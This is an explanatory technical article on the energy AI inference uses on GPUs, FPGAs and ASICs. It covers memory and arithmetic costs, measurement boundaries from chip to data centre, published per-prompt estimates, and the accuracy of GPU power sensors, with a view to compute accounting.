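# Energy per inference on FPGAs, GPUs and application-specific chips, and its reliability for compute accounting

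## What is energy per inference, and what sets it?

Energy per inference is the electricity a machine uses to run a trained neural network once. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are adjusted during training. Inference happens after training and uses the weights unchanged to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label. For a language model, both input and output are text, which the model processes in units called tokens, often a word or part of one.

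Running a model "once" can mean processing one image, generating one token or producing one response. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a language model with 32 billion weights, Qwen 3 32B, at 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation, on a recent Nvidia chip handling up to 512 requests together. The answers averaged 627 tokens, so each response used 95 joules. Both figures are energy per inference, and neither is much use unless the task is stated.

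### Joules, watts and watt-hours

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. Electricity bills use the watt-hour, the energy a one-watt load consumes in an hour, or 3,600 joules.

Energy is power summed over time. When the power is steady, energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 300 watts for two seconds uses 600 joules, or 0.17 watt-hours, and if it finished 100 requests in that time, each used an average of 6 joules. When the power varies, an engineer takes readings at short intervals, multiplies each by the length of its interval and adds the results.

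A chip's power draw varies with the work it is doing. Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, published a power trace of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, running a single job for ten seconds. The chip drew about 55 watts before the job, and its power rose when the computation started and fell back when it ended. They count the energy below the 55-watt line as static and the energy above it as dynamic. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, compared A100 runs whose durations agreed within 10% and found that their energy use differed by as much as 6.6 times. A job's energy use therefore cannot be calculated from its duration and one average wattage for the chip.

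### GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip whose arithmetic units, memories and wires are fixed when it is made. The user supplies instructions that control what the arithmetic units do at each step. Thousands of these units work in parallel, which suits neural networks because most of their work consists of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers).

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuit the customer can configure after manufacture. The factory makes a grid of small logic blocks, multipliers and memories, joined by wires with switches between them. The customer then loads a configuration file that sets what each block computes and which wires connect. This lets a designer build a pipeline for one network, with numbers of whatever width that network needs, but the switches take up area and lengthen the paths signals travel.

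The designer of an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) fixes its circuit before manufacture to suit a narrow class of work, which can include more than one task. Google's TPU, the best-known example in AI, is programmable and can run many different models, as long as they consist mostly of the operations it was designed for.

Flexible hardware uses extra energy on every operation. For an ordinary processor on a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) assumes that fetching each instruction and reading the registers that hold its inputs takes about 13 picojoules, while an 8-bit multiply-and-add takes 0.1. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and the nanometre label names a generation of manufacturing, with smaller numbers being newer.) These figures are inputs to a design model rather than measurements, but even if they are a few times too high or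 too low, the arithmetic uses only a small fraction of the energy.

Norman Jouppi of Google gave the same diagnosis in a talk about the TPU. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, described the remedy as a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers in which each unit passes numbers to its neighbour. The chip reuses each number it fetches more than 100 times, and Jouppi says the overhead per calculation falls more than tenfold. That figure comes from a vendor, but the mechanism is not disputed, and GPU makers have adopted a version of it. Modern GPUs contain dedicated matrix units alongside their general-purpose vector units, which makes them partly application-specific. Karfakis and colleagues report that a vector operation uses roughly 18 times as much energy as a matrix operation on the same chip.

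Each design can also lose its advantage. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), describes GPUs that waste energy by writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back, and FPGAs whose pipelines are partly idle because the network maps badly onto the grid. An ASIC does badly when a new model includes an operation its circuit lacks, because the host processor then has to do that work.

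### Where a chip's power goes

The same formula describes the power of all three kinds of chip:

**power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency + static power**

The first part is switching power. Every wire and transistor on a chip holds electric charge when it carries a 1, and its capacitance is the charge it holds per volt. Raising a wire from 0 to 1 draws energy from the supply equal to capacitance times voltage squared. Half of that energy turns to heat as the wire rises to 1, and the other half when it drops back to 0. Activity is the share of the chip's capacitance that charges up in an average clock cycle, and clock frequency is the number of cycles per second.

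Activity depends on the data as well as the program, so the energy per operation varies even on one chip at one clock speed. For 16-bit matrix operations on the A100, Karfakis and colleagues use 0.70 picojoules per FLOP (one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication) when the inputs are real data, and 0.37 when they are zeros added as padding, because zeros flip fewer wires.

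Voltage affects energy per inference more than clock speed does. Halving the clock speed at the same voltage halves the switching power, but an arithmetic-heavy job then takes twice as long, so its switching energy doesn't change. A slower clock can save energy because it usually allows a lower voltage. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage reduces switching energy by 19%.

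Static power is what the chip draws regardless of the work it is doing. Some of it leaks through transistors that are nominally off, and some goes to circuits that have to stay on. Delestrac and colleagues measured the idle A100 at about 55 watts with its clock locked at the base speed and around 80 watts at the faster boost setting. When they ran one training step of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, static energy made up about 40% of the total whichever software optimisations they switched on. A chip that runs slowly or waits for data draws static power for longer per unit of work, so idle time adds to the energy of every inference.

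### The cost of moving data

Distance affects energy through the capacitance term in the formula. A wire's capacitance grows in proportion to its length, according to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, which give 1.7 picofarads per centimetre as an example. At one volt, charging the wire once takes 1.7 picojoules per centimetre, or 0.17 per millimetre. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, uses nearly the same number, 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre, for the wiring inside memory chips.

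A large network's weights do not fit on the processor, so they sit in separate memory chips. In data-centre accelerators, these are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM mounted beside the processor. For the A100, Karfakis and colleagues put the energy of fetching a byte at 12.7 picojoules from the small memory next to the arithmetic units, 37.7 from the larger cache that the whole chip shares, and 104.9 from HBM. Fetching one 16-bit weight from HBM therefore takes about 210 picojoules, 150 times the 1.4 picojoules needed for the multiplication and addition that use it once.

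Older versions of this comparison are still cited, often without their date. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit memory access and a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation, and describes these figures as typical of modern processes. They come from Mark Horowitz's 2014 data for a 45-nanometre process. Memory access still uses more energy than arithmetic, but the memory figure is two to three times too high for a recent data-centre GPU.

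Recent figures also differ, mostly because they include different parts of the data's path from memory to where the processor uses it. The 104.9 picojoules per byte is 13.1 per bit, of which only 4.6 is used in the memory and the rest in moving the bit across the processor. *RPU* cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a newer generation, counting only the memory. Delestrac and colleagues measured 2,090 picojoules per 32-byte access on an A100, or 8.2 per bit. They intended this as a lower bound and tuned the access pattern until the energy stopped falling. Using a published memory figure without checking what it includes could easily lead to an error of a factor of three or four.

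For the H100, the A100's successor, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses the coefficients in the last row below. These coefficients and those in the first A100 row are based on the same benchmark measurements, which Antepara and colleagues published in 2025, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Chip process | Arithmetic, per operation | Off-chip memory, per bit | Source |
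|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | a few pJ | 20–41 pJ | Patel and Singh, from 2014 data |
| 7 nm (A100) | 0.70 pJ | 13.1 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| 7 nm (A100) | not measured | 8.2 pJ, a lower bound | Delestrac and colleagues |
| 4 nm class (H100) | 0.52 pJ | 11.7 pJ | Vartziotis and colleagues |

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Because fetching a weight takes so much more energy than using it, the energy of an inference depends heavily on how many times the chip uses each weight it fetches. In language models, this reuse follows two quite different patterns.

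In the prefill phase, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. The chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token, so a 500-token prompt gets 500 uses from one fetch. The arithmetic units are busy, and their speed limits how fast prefill runs.

During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. Each step reads all the weights again and produces one token per request. For this reason, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes inference as inherently memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits how fast it runs and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. According to Chung and colleagues, decode also accounts for most of the time and energy of a typical request.

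Batching requests lets a server avoid reading the weights separately for each one. The server reads the weights once per step and applies them to every request in the batch, so a batch of 64 yields 64 tokens per read.

Batching does nothing for the other thing a model has to read, its stored context. Rather than process the whole text afresh at each step, a model keeps some intermediate numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. The size of this store in bytes is

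**2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number**

where the 2 stands for keys plus values, and heads are parallel copies of the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number that makes 131 kilobytes per token, and Patel and Singh list 537 megabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens. Llama 2 7B is slightly smaller but keeps separate keys and values for every head, and needs 2.1 gigabytes for the same text. Each request has its own store, and the chip reads all of it at every step.

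### A simple model of energy per token

These pieces add up to an estimate for one generated token:

**energy per token = (energy to read the weights + idle power × step time) / batch size + arithmetic + reading the request's stored context**

The energy inside the brackets is shared across the batch, while the other two terms apply in full to each token. This is a special case of the formula Karfakis and colleagues use, which multiplies the count of each operation and of bytes moved by the energy each one takes, then adds static power times duration. Their full version predicted the measured energy of single-GPU inference with an average error of 3.4%, without being fitted to those runs, so the approach seems sound even if the short version is cruder.

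For example, a model like Llama 3 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, running on an A100, reads 8 billion weights at half a byte each, or 4 gigabytes, per step. At 104.9 picojoules per byte, this uses 0.42 joules. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations, which use 0.011 joules at 0.70 picojoules each. (Vartziotis and colleagues count six operations per weight, but that is the usual count for training, where the computation also runs backwards through the network.) If each request has a stored context of 1,024 tokens, reading its 134 megabytes uses 0.014 joules.

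The remaining term is idle power, which is 80 watts at the boost clock. If memory bandwidth limits the speed, each step takes as long as reading the weights and all the stored contexts at the A100's rated 2.04 terabytes per second, which is 2.0 milliseconds for a single request and 6.2 milliseconds for 64 requests.

| Millijoules per token | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 420 | 6.6 |
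| Idle power | 162 | 7.7 |
| Arithmetic | 11 | 11 |
| Reading the stored context | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 607 | 40 |

With the same model and chip, a request processed alone uses fifteen times as much energy per token as one in a batch of 64. For the single request, 96% of the energy goes to reading weights and keeping the chip powered, and under 2% goes to arithmetic. In the batch of 64, arithmetic uses more energy than reading weights (the two are equal at a batch of about 37), and the stored context accounts for the largest share. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens therefore has a larger effect in the batch, where energy per token rises from 40 to 98 millijoules, than for the single request, where it rises by about 10%, to 665 millijoules.

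Vartziotis and colleagues cite a measurement that provides a rough check. A model of this size used 0.00927 watt-hours to read 500 tokens and write 500. That is 33 joules, or 67 millijoules per generated token when the energy for reading the prompt is included, which falls between the two columns and much nearer the second. The fifteenfold gap between the columns is probably wider than most operators would see, since Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy by a factor of three to five.

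The figures for the single request are also less reliable. Using the lower bound from Delestrac and colleagues for memory would cut the 607 millijoules to about 440, but including what the model omits would raise the total. A GPU's matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, and with one request in the batch, most of each block is zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding can multiply the number of operations by up to 64, which at 0.37 picojoules per operation would add about 370 millijoules. Software can avoid the padding by switching to the vector units, but at about 13 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic would then use around 210 millijoules instead of 11. The model also omits the energy used to unpack 4-bit weights and everything outside the GPU.

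Dividing each step's energy by its duration gives the power that a meter on the chip would show, about 300 watts for the single request and 410 watts for the batch. The A100's limit is 400 watts, so a real one would run the batch slightly slower. The meter reading for the batch is only a little over a third higher than for the single request, though the batch produces 21 times as many tokens per second.

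Compute accounting means establishing how much computation someone did and matching it to the uses they declared. Energy measurements might help because every chip draws electricity when it computes, and a meter can record that draw without anyone seeing the model, code or data. If the energy per inference were known and steady, dividing the metered energy by it would give the number of inferences.

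## Which equipment does a figure include?

Dividing metered energy by a figure for energy per inference gives the right number of inferences only if the meter and the figure cover the same equipment. A figure's system boundary is the set of equipment whose electricity it includes. A GPU's built-in sensor has a narrower boundary than the electricity meter at a data centre's gate, which can read about twice as much for the same work.

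### From the chip to the building

Two sources give figures for most of the steps between those readings. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy Google's machines used to answer text prompts to its AI assistant, Gemini. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate that starts from the power ratings of Nvidia's H100.

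The narrowest boundary is the processor chip. Few people measure a data-centre GPU at this level, because Nvidia's sensor covers the whole board, including the memory stacks and the regulators that lower the supply voltage. Based on the coefficients of Karfakis and colleagues, the memory stacks use about a quarter of the energy when an A100 runs a model with 8 billion weights for a single request.

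A figure for a whole server also includes the power used by the host processor and its memory, network cards, and fans, plus the electricity that the power supplies lose as heat. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but Epoch AI notes that a server with eight of them can draw 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per GPU.

Studies leave out the network more often than any other equipment. Elsworth and colleagues count the links between accelerators in the same machine. They exclude the internet, which Google does not control, and the network inside the data centre, whose share of the energy they estimate to be negligible for a text prompt.

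Operators also keep spare machines switched on for traffic peaks and breakdowns. These machines draw power while serving no requests, and a benchmark on a single busy machine doesn't count that power.

The last step is cooling and power delivery. Data-centre operators summarise it as power usage effectiveness:

**PUE = energy entering the data centre / energy reaching its computing equipment**

Google's data centres average a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, so each joule used by the servers requires another 0.09 joules elsewhere in the building. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, an online tool for comparing models, uses 1.45 as the US average. *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?*, from the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, cites the researcher Sasha Luccioni as saying that cooling uses up to 40% of a data centre's electricity. At 40%, the PUE would be at least 1.67. A low PUE doesn't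 show that the computing is efficient, because fans inside servers and idle servers both count as computing equipment. A hall full of idle machines can therefore have an excellent PUE.

| Boundary | Epoch AI: rated watts per H100 | Elsworth and colleagues: watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator boards | 700 | 0.14 |
| Plus the rest of the server | 1,275 | 0.20 |
| Plus idle spare machines | not counted | 0.22 |
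| Plus cooling and power delivery | about 1,500 | 0.24 |

The total is 2.1 times the accelerators' share in the first column and 1.7 times in the second. The first column uses power ratings, and a server's rating allows for every part running at maximum power at once, whereas the second uses the average power Google's machines drew. Someone estimating the accelerators' share of a site's electricity use would get 47% with the first set of ratios and 58% with the second.

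Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that chips use less than half of an AI data centre's power and that much of the rest goes to cooling. That is plausible for an average building, but at Google cooling and power delivery together use only 8%. The median prompt would have used 0.32 watt-hours instead of 0.24 if the same machines had been in a building with a PUE of 1.45.

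### How Google arrived at 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues work at Google and are measuring their own company's service, but they publish their formulas. They list every model that serves the Gemini app, including those that classify and route prompts, and identify the machines that run each. They read power at the machines' power supplies, multiply each machine's hourly average power by the time it was allocated to a model, and multiply the result by the site's PUE. They then divide by the number of prompts over a day or longer to get energy per prompt.

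The figures for each component come from subtracting the building's overhead from the total, then the idle energy (a machine's idle power times its idle hours). The remainder is split between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each draws.

Google also calculated energy per prompt the way a typical benchmark would, and got 0.10 watt-hours instead of 0.24. The lower figure counts only accelerators, and only those in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Across all of Google's data centres, accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt. Of the 2.4-fold gap, selecting those data centres therefore accounts for a factor of 1.4, and leaving out other equipment for a factor of 1.7.

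Outsiders have used similar multipliers. AI Energy Score, a public project that tests models on H100s, suggests adding 30% for the host and then applying a PUE of 1.2, for a total multiplier of 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU energy. Google's 1.72 falls between the two, so either rule seems good enough for a large, busy service.

Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold disagreement between two benchmarks of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B (about 1.7 watt-hours per prompt against 0.28). Differences in which equipment is counted can't explain a gap that large. Batching probably matters more. AI Energy Score processes one request at a time, while ML.ENERGY, the benchmark from Chung's group, batches requests as a real server would.

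Elsworth and colleagues report a median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, but this is one model's average, not the median of individual prompts. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and found the one that served the prompt at the halfway mark. They preferred a median because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest and would pull up the mean. These prompts are either very long or run on underused machines.

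The median is a fair description of a typical prompt but a poor basis for estimating totals. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a model that uses 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and 40% go to one that uses 2.4. The median is 0.24 watt-hours, but dividing the metered energy by the number of prompts would give the mean, about 1.1.

The figure also excludes training, data storage and the user's own device. It does not cover images or video either, according to *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (Axios, 2025). Google did not publish the number of tokens in the median prompt or name the model behind it, so nobody outside the company can convert 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) into energy per token or per operation.

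The figure is also specific to May 2025. By the same method, the median prompt a year earlier used 33 times as much energy, or about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to higher machine utilization. They list smaller models among the causes. Because the median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, moving most users to a smaller model would lower it immediately.

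### Other estimates near 0.3 watt-hours

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a parenthetical remark in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say how the figure was calculated or which equipment it covers. If "average" means the mean, the figure is not comparable with Google's median. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI*, which answers the same question for teachers, cites Epoch AI's estimate instead of a measurement by OpenAI.

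Epoch AI calculated that estimate, about 0.3 watt-hours, from public specifications and educated guesses. It assumed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, uses 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight and 500 tokens per answer, a query takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second at its peak, so at an assumed 10% utilisation the query occupies one GPU for about a second. Epoch AI assumed an average draw of 70% of the 1,500 watts in the table above, which gives 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours.

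Most of these inputs are uncertain, and Epoch AI says other assumptions would give estimates from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. Alex de Vries used a similar method for an older, widely quoted estimate of 3 watt-hours. The main difference is that de Vries assumed 2,000 output tokens per query instead of 500.

So the three figures agree less than they appear to. Google measured a median that covered a wide range of equipment, Altman gave an average that covered an unknown range, and Epoch AI calculated the energy of a hypothetical query with no allowance for spare machines. Their closeness is still some evidence that the rough size is right. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large-scale serving and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. An ordinary text query in 2025 probably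 used a few tenths of a watt-hour, but I would not rely on the second decimal place.

Ostrovsky gives a higher figure for July 2026, about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot to answer a 100-word message. This figure also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it does not show that chatbots have become less efficient.

### Reasoning models and agents

Long tasks use far more energy. *Energy Use per AI Inference Task* (Laurent, 2026) reports the Microsoft study's estimate of 3.91 watt-hours for long reasoning answers, in which the model writes out many intermediate steps. Long inputs also increase energy use. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 for one with 100,000. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) inferred the hardware behind 30 commercial models from their public response speeds, and its highest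 estimates exceed 29 watt-hours for a long prompt.

Companies have published very little data that could be used to check these numbers. The researcher Eric Masanet told Marketplace that their environmental reports have no separate line for AI (*How much is AI contributing to climate change?*, 2026).

In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, which outsiders cannot run on their own hardware. The group ran more than 20 open models on known hardware, over 2,400 times in total, varying the batching and how each model was spread across chips. For each closed model, the group finds the open models whose observed performance is most similar and projects the closed model's energy use from their measured power curves. It calibrates the results against the few figures that companies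 have disclosed.

CLEER estimates Gemini's energy use differently because outsiders have no tool for measuring the energy of Google's TPUs. It starts from Google's own accelerator figure and adjusts it for each model's observed performance, so its Gemini estimates are not an independent check on that figure.

CLEER uses a wide boundary that includes accelerators, host servers, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution. According to results listed by VTC News, Claude Fable 5 uses an estimated 2.8 watt-hours for an ordinary chat and 76.2 for an agentic task, in which the model works through many steps on its own for an hour or two. The estimates are 1.36 and 42.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.08 and 5.29 for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The chat figures cover a whole session, so they are not directly comparable with Google's 0.24 watt-hours for one prompt. Replacing the default PUE of 1.45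 with Google's 1.09 would lower the estimate for Fable 5's agentic task from 76.2 to 57 watt-hours.

CLEER also gives every model the same number of tokens, which favours models that write longer responses. Jegham, who built the comparison tool, told reporters that Claude Sonnet produces nearly 60% more tokens than Claude Opus.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked 1,138 of his own prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he estimates that his median session used about 600 watt-hours. That is eight times CLEER's figure for an agentic task on Fable 5. Hausfather had no meter either, and multiplied the token counts in his logs by published energy factors. His estimates range from 250 to 1,200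 watt-hours, depending on how much energy he assumed for re-reading text that the server had already processed and stored.

An agent reads far more tokens than it writes, so the footprint per token also depends on which tokens are counted. Boettiger calculates that dividing by output tokens alone would make the footprint per token look 10 to 20 times larger than dividing by all tokens.

### A laptop against a data-centre GPU

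In *GreenBench*, Kannan, Firke and colleagues (2026) ran five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip. They concluded that, for a single user, the laptop uses 30 to 40 times less energy per token than data-centre GPUs.

Apple's software reported a peak of 0.47 watts for the laptop's CPU and GPU together, excluding memory. Kannan and colleagues assumed 10 watts for the whole laptop, based on Apple's thermal specifications and another group's figure of 6.5 to 8.2 watts for a model with 1 billion weights. A meter at the wall socket, which the industry benchmark MLPerf requires for its power results, would have measured the whole laptop's power directly.

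Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, took 19.9 milliseconds per token, so the two boundaries give:

- CPU and GPU only: 0.47 W × 0.0199 s = 0.0094 joules
- whole laptop, assumed: 10 W × 0.0199 s = 0.20 joules

The second figure is 21 times the first, and the ratio is the same for all five models because only the wattage changes.

Leaving out memory is especially misleading here because the laptop reads nearly all of the 4.7-gigabyte compressed model for every token. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, cites 3.9 picojoules per bit for an older generation of data-centre memory. If the laptop's memory is about as efficient, reading the model takes 0.15 joules per token, or 16 times the narrow figure.

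The narrow reading looks too low even for the parts it covers. An energy of 0.0094 joules spread over 4.7 gigabytes is 0.25 picojoules per bit, about enough to move each bit one millimetre along a wire, which leaves almost nothing for arithmetic. Some of the speeds are also doubtful. Kannan and colleagues report 96.9 tokens per second for Qwen on short answers, which would require reading about 455 gigabytes per second from memory that can deliver 273.

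The H100 figure of 4 joules per token is 400 watts divided by an assumed 100 tokens per second. On that basis, the two 7-billion-weight models use 18 to 20 times less energy on the laptop. The ratio reaches 44 only when a 3-billion-weight model on the laptop is compared with a 7-billion-weight model on the H100.

The larger problem is that the H100 in this comparison serves only one person. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that batching justifies the power draw of data-centre GPUs, and commercial services do batch. Vartziotis and colleagues cite a measurement for a model of about this size that comes to 0.067 joules per generated token. If that measurement covers only the GPU, multiplying it by Google's ratio of 1.72 gives 0.115 joules per token for the full data centre.

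| Boundary for the laptop | Joules per token | Against an H100 with one user (4 J) | Against a shared server (0.115 J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU only | 0.0094 | about 430 times less | 12 times less |
| Whole laptop, assumed | 0.20 | 20 times less | 1.7 times more |

Whether the laptop or a shared server uses less energy per token therefore depends on which equipment is counted. The 10 watts assumed for the laptop is probably too low as well. Adolf cites Apple's peak measurements for two desktop Macs running language models: 200 watts for one whose memory delivers 819 gigabytes per second, and 300 watts for one that delivers 1,200. Both deliver about 4 gigabytes per second for each watt. At that ratio, the M4 Pro laptop would draw nearly 70 watts and use 1.3 joules per token, almost 12 times as much as the shared server. This is an upper limit because peak power overstates average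 power, so the true figure is probably between 0.20 and 1.3 joules.

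## How accurate and repeatable is a measurement on one machine?

Two people who include the same equipment can still get different energy figures for the same task, because instruments have errors and a machine's power draw changes from run to run. Accuracy is how close a reading is to the true value. Repeatability is how closely readings agree when someone measures the same task again on the same machine in the same way. For example, a kitchen scale that always shows 105 grams for a 100-gram weight is repeatable but reads 5% too high.

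The usual measure of repeatability is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their mean. If a task uses 100 joules on average with a standard deviation of 4 joules, the coefficient of variation is 0.04, or 4%.

### Sensors, counters and meters

Most energy figures for Nvidia GPUs come from a sensor on the card itself. Current enters the card through a shunt resistor, a part with a very small known resistance. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found one with shunts of 0.005 ohms. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across the resistor, which is proportional to the current, then calculates the current and multiplies it by the supply voltage to get power. If the resistor's true value differs from its label by 3%, every power reading is off by about 3%. Software gets the readings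 from Nvidia's management library, NVML, or from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on it.

An energy counter keeps a running total in millijoules, so the user finds a job's energy by subtracting the reading before it from the reading after. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on the counter because the only power reading available was a one-second average, which blurs short events such as a brief decode phase. The counter advances in steps, so it is imprecise for very short jobs. *MelT* (2026) therefore repeats the job until the counter has moved at least 30 steps, which keeps the rounding error to roughly 3%.

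An external meter sits between the power supply and the equipment. Metering a single card is awkward because its power arrives by several routes, including up to 75 watts through the slot that holds it. Yang and colleagues used a special riser card to measure the slot's power too, except for one low-voltage line that can carry 10 watts. Their meter took 5,000 readings a second. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-design meter of the same name that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in parts.

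External meters have errors of their own. Van der Vlugt and colleagues combine them as follows, where U and I are the voltage and current, and E marks the error in each:

**power error = √((U × E_I)² + (I × E_U)² + (E_I × E_U)²)**

The meter that Yang and colleagues used has rated errors of 0.5 amps and 0.1 volts. For a card drawing 150 watts at 12 volts, these combine to an error of 6.1 watts, or 4%. At 300 watts, the error is about 2%. Laboratory meters are much more accurate but expensive, and most researchers have no meter at all. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual reason, that external meters need dedicated equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster.

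### What tests on 70 GPUs found

Yang and colleagues tested over 70 Nvidia GPUs of more than 25 models, from twelve generations of chip design. Their program switches between heavy work and sleep, so the card's power follows a square wave whose height and timing they control. They had physical access to about 20 of the cards and could connect those to the external meter. For the rest, they compared the sensor's readings with the known timing of the load.

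Under a steady load, the sensor's readings rose almost perfectly linearly with the external meter's, but the slope was wrong by up to about 5% in most cases. On an H100 drawing 700 watts, a 5% error is 35 watts, while Nvidia's documentation specified an accuracy of 5 watts. The slope differed between cards of the same model, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, which is what resistor tolerances would produce. A calibration fault in the external meter would have shifted all the cards the same way, so it can't explain the differences between them.

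Yang and colleagues also found that the A100's sensor gives a new reading every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so it omits power drawn in the other 75. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap. When they ran one short computation four times in a row on an A100, the nvidia-smi readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

How much this matters depends on the job. If the load repeats every 100 milliseconds, the 25-millisecond window keeps falling on the same part of the cycle, and which part is random. The standard deviation of the error reached 30% in that case. Adding 25-millisecond pauses, so that the window fell on different parts of the cycle, reduced it to below 5%. A busy language-model server should be much less affected. In the earlier example of an A100 running a model with 8 billion weights, a decode step took 2 to 6 milliseconds, so each window would cover at least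 four steps.

Yang and colleagues turned their findings into a procedure:

- Repeat the program 32 times, or for at least five seconds, with eight short pauses if the sensor skips part of the runtime.
- Do this four times, with a random delay before each trial.
- Discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest to line up with the computation.

The procedure was tested on nine real programs, including image recognition and a language model. Running a program once and using the nvidia-smi reading gave an average error of 39.27%, and up to 70% in the worst cases. The procedure cut the average to 4.89%. The widely quoted 35% improvement comes from this drop and is measured in percentage points. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) presents it as a result for the A100 and H100, but two of the three test set-ups used a gaming card, the RTX 3090,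 and the third used an A100.

The remaining error was between 4.5% and 5.4% in all three set-ups, matching each card's error under a steady load. Better technique had removed the timing errors but not the calibration error. Correcting each card's readings with the slope and offset from the meter would have removed nearly all of that too.

### Newer drivers, counters and chips

Driver updates have changed what the same nvidia-smi query returns. On most cards of the 2020 Ampere generation, it returned a one-second average until March 2023, then a 100-millisecond average under driver version 530. Later drivers went back to the one-second average and moved the faster reading to a new "instant" option. The A100, also an Ampere card, returned a 25-millisecond average under every driver. On the H100, the default query returns a one-second average. Yang and colleagues describe the one-second figure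 as a running average of the instant one, so it probably doesn't recover the 75% of the runtime that the instant reading misses.

Measurement was worse on one newer product, Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and an ordinary processor in one package. Its GPU reading covers only 20 of every 100 milliseconds. The "instant" option, supposedly for the GPU, also includes the processor and apparently its memory.

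The software that fetches the reading can also introduce errors. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image-recognition networks on an H100 in a server connected to a calibrated laboratory meter. They tried to sample power through nvidia-smi ten times a second. An epoch (one pass through the training data) lasted about 12 seconds and should have produced over 100 samples, but 39% of epochs produced ten or fewer. The correlation between the sensor's energy and the meter's was only 0.64 per epoch, compared with 0.99 when they called NVML directly. Over a complete training run the gaps mostly evened out, and the correlation was 0.99 with either tool.

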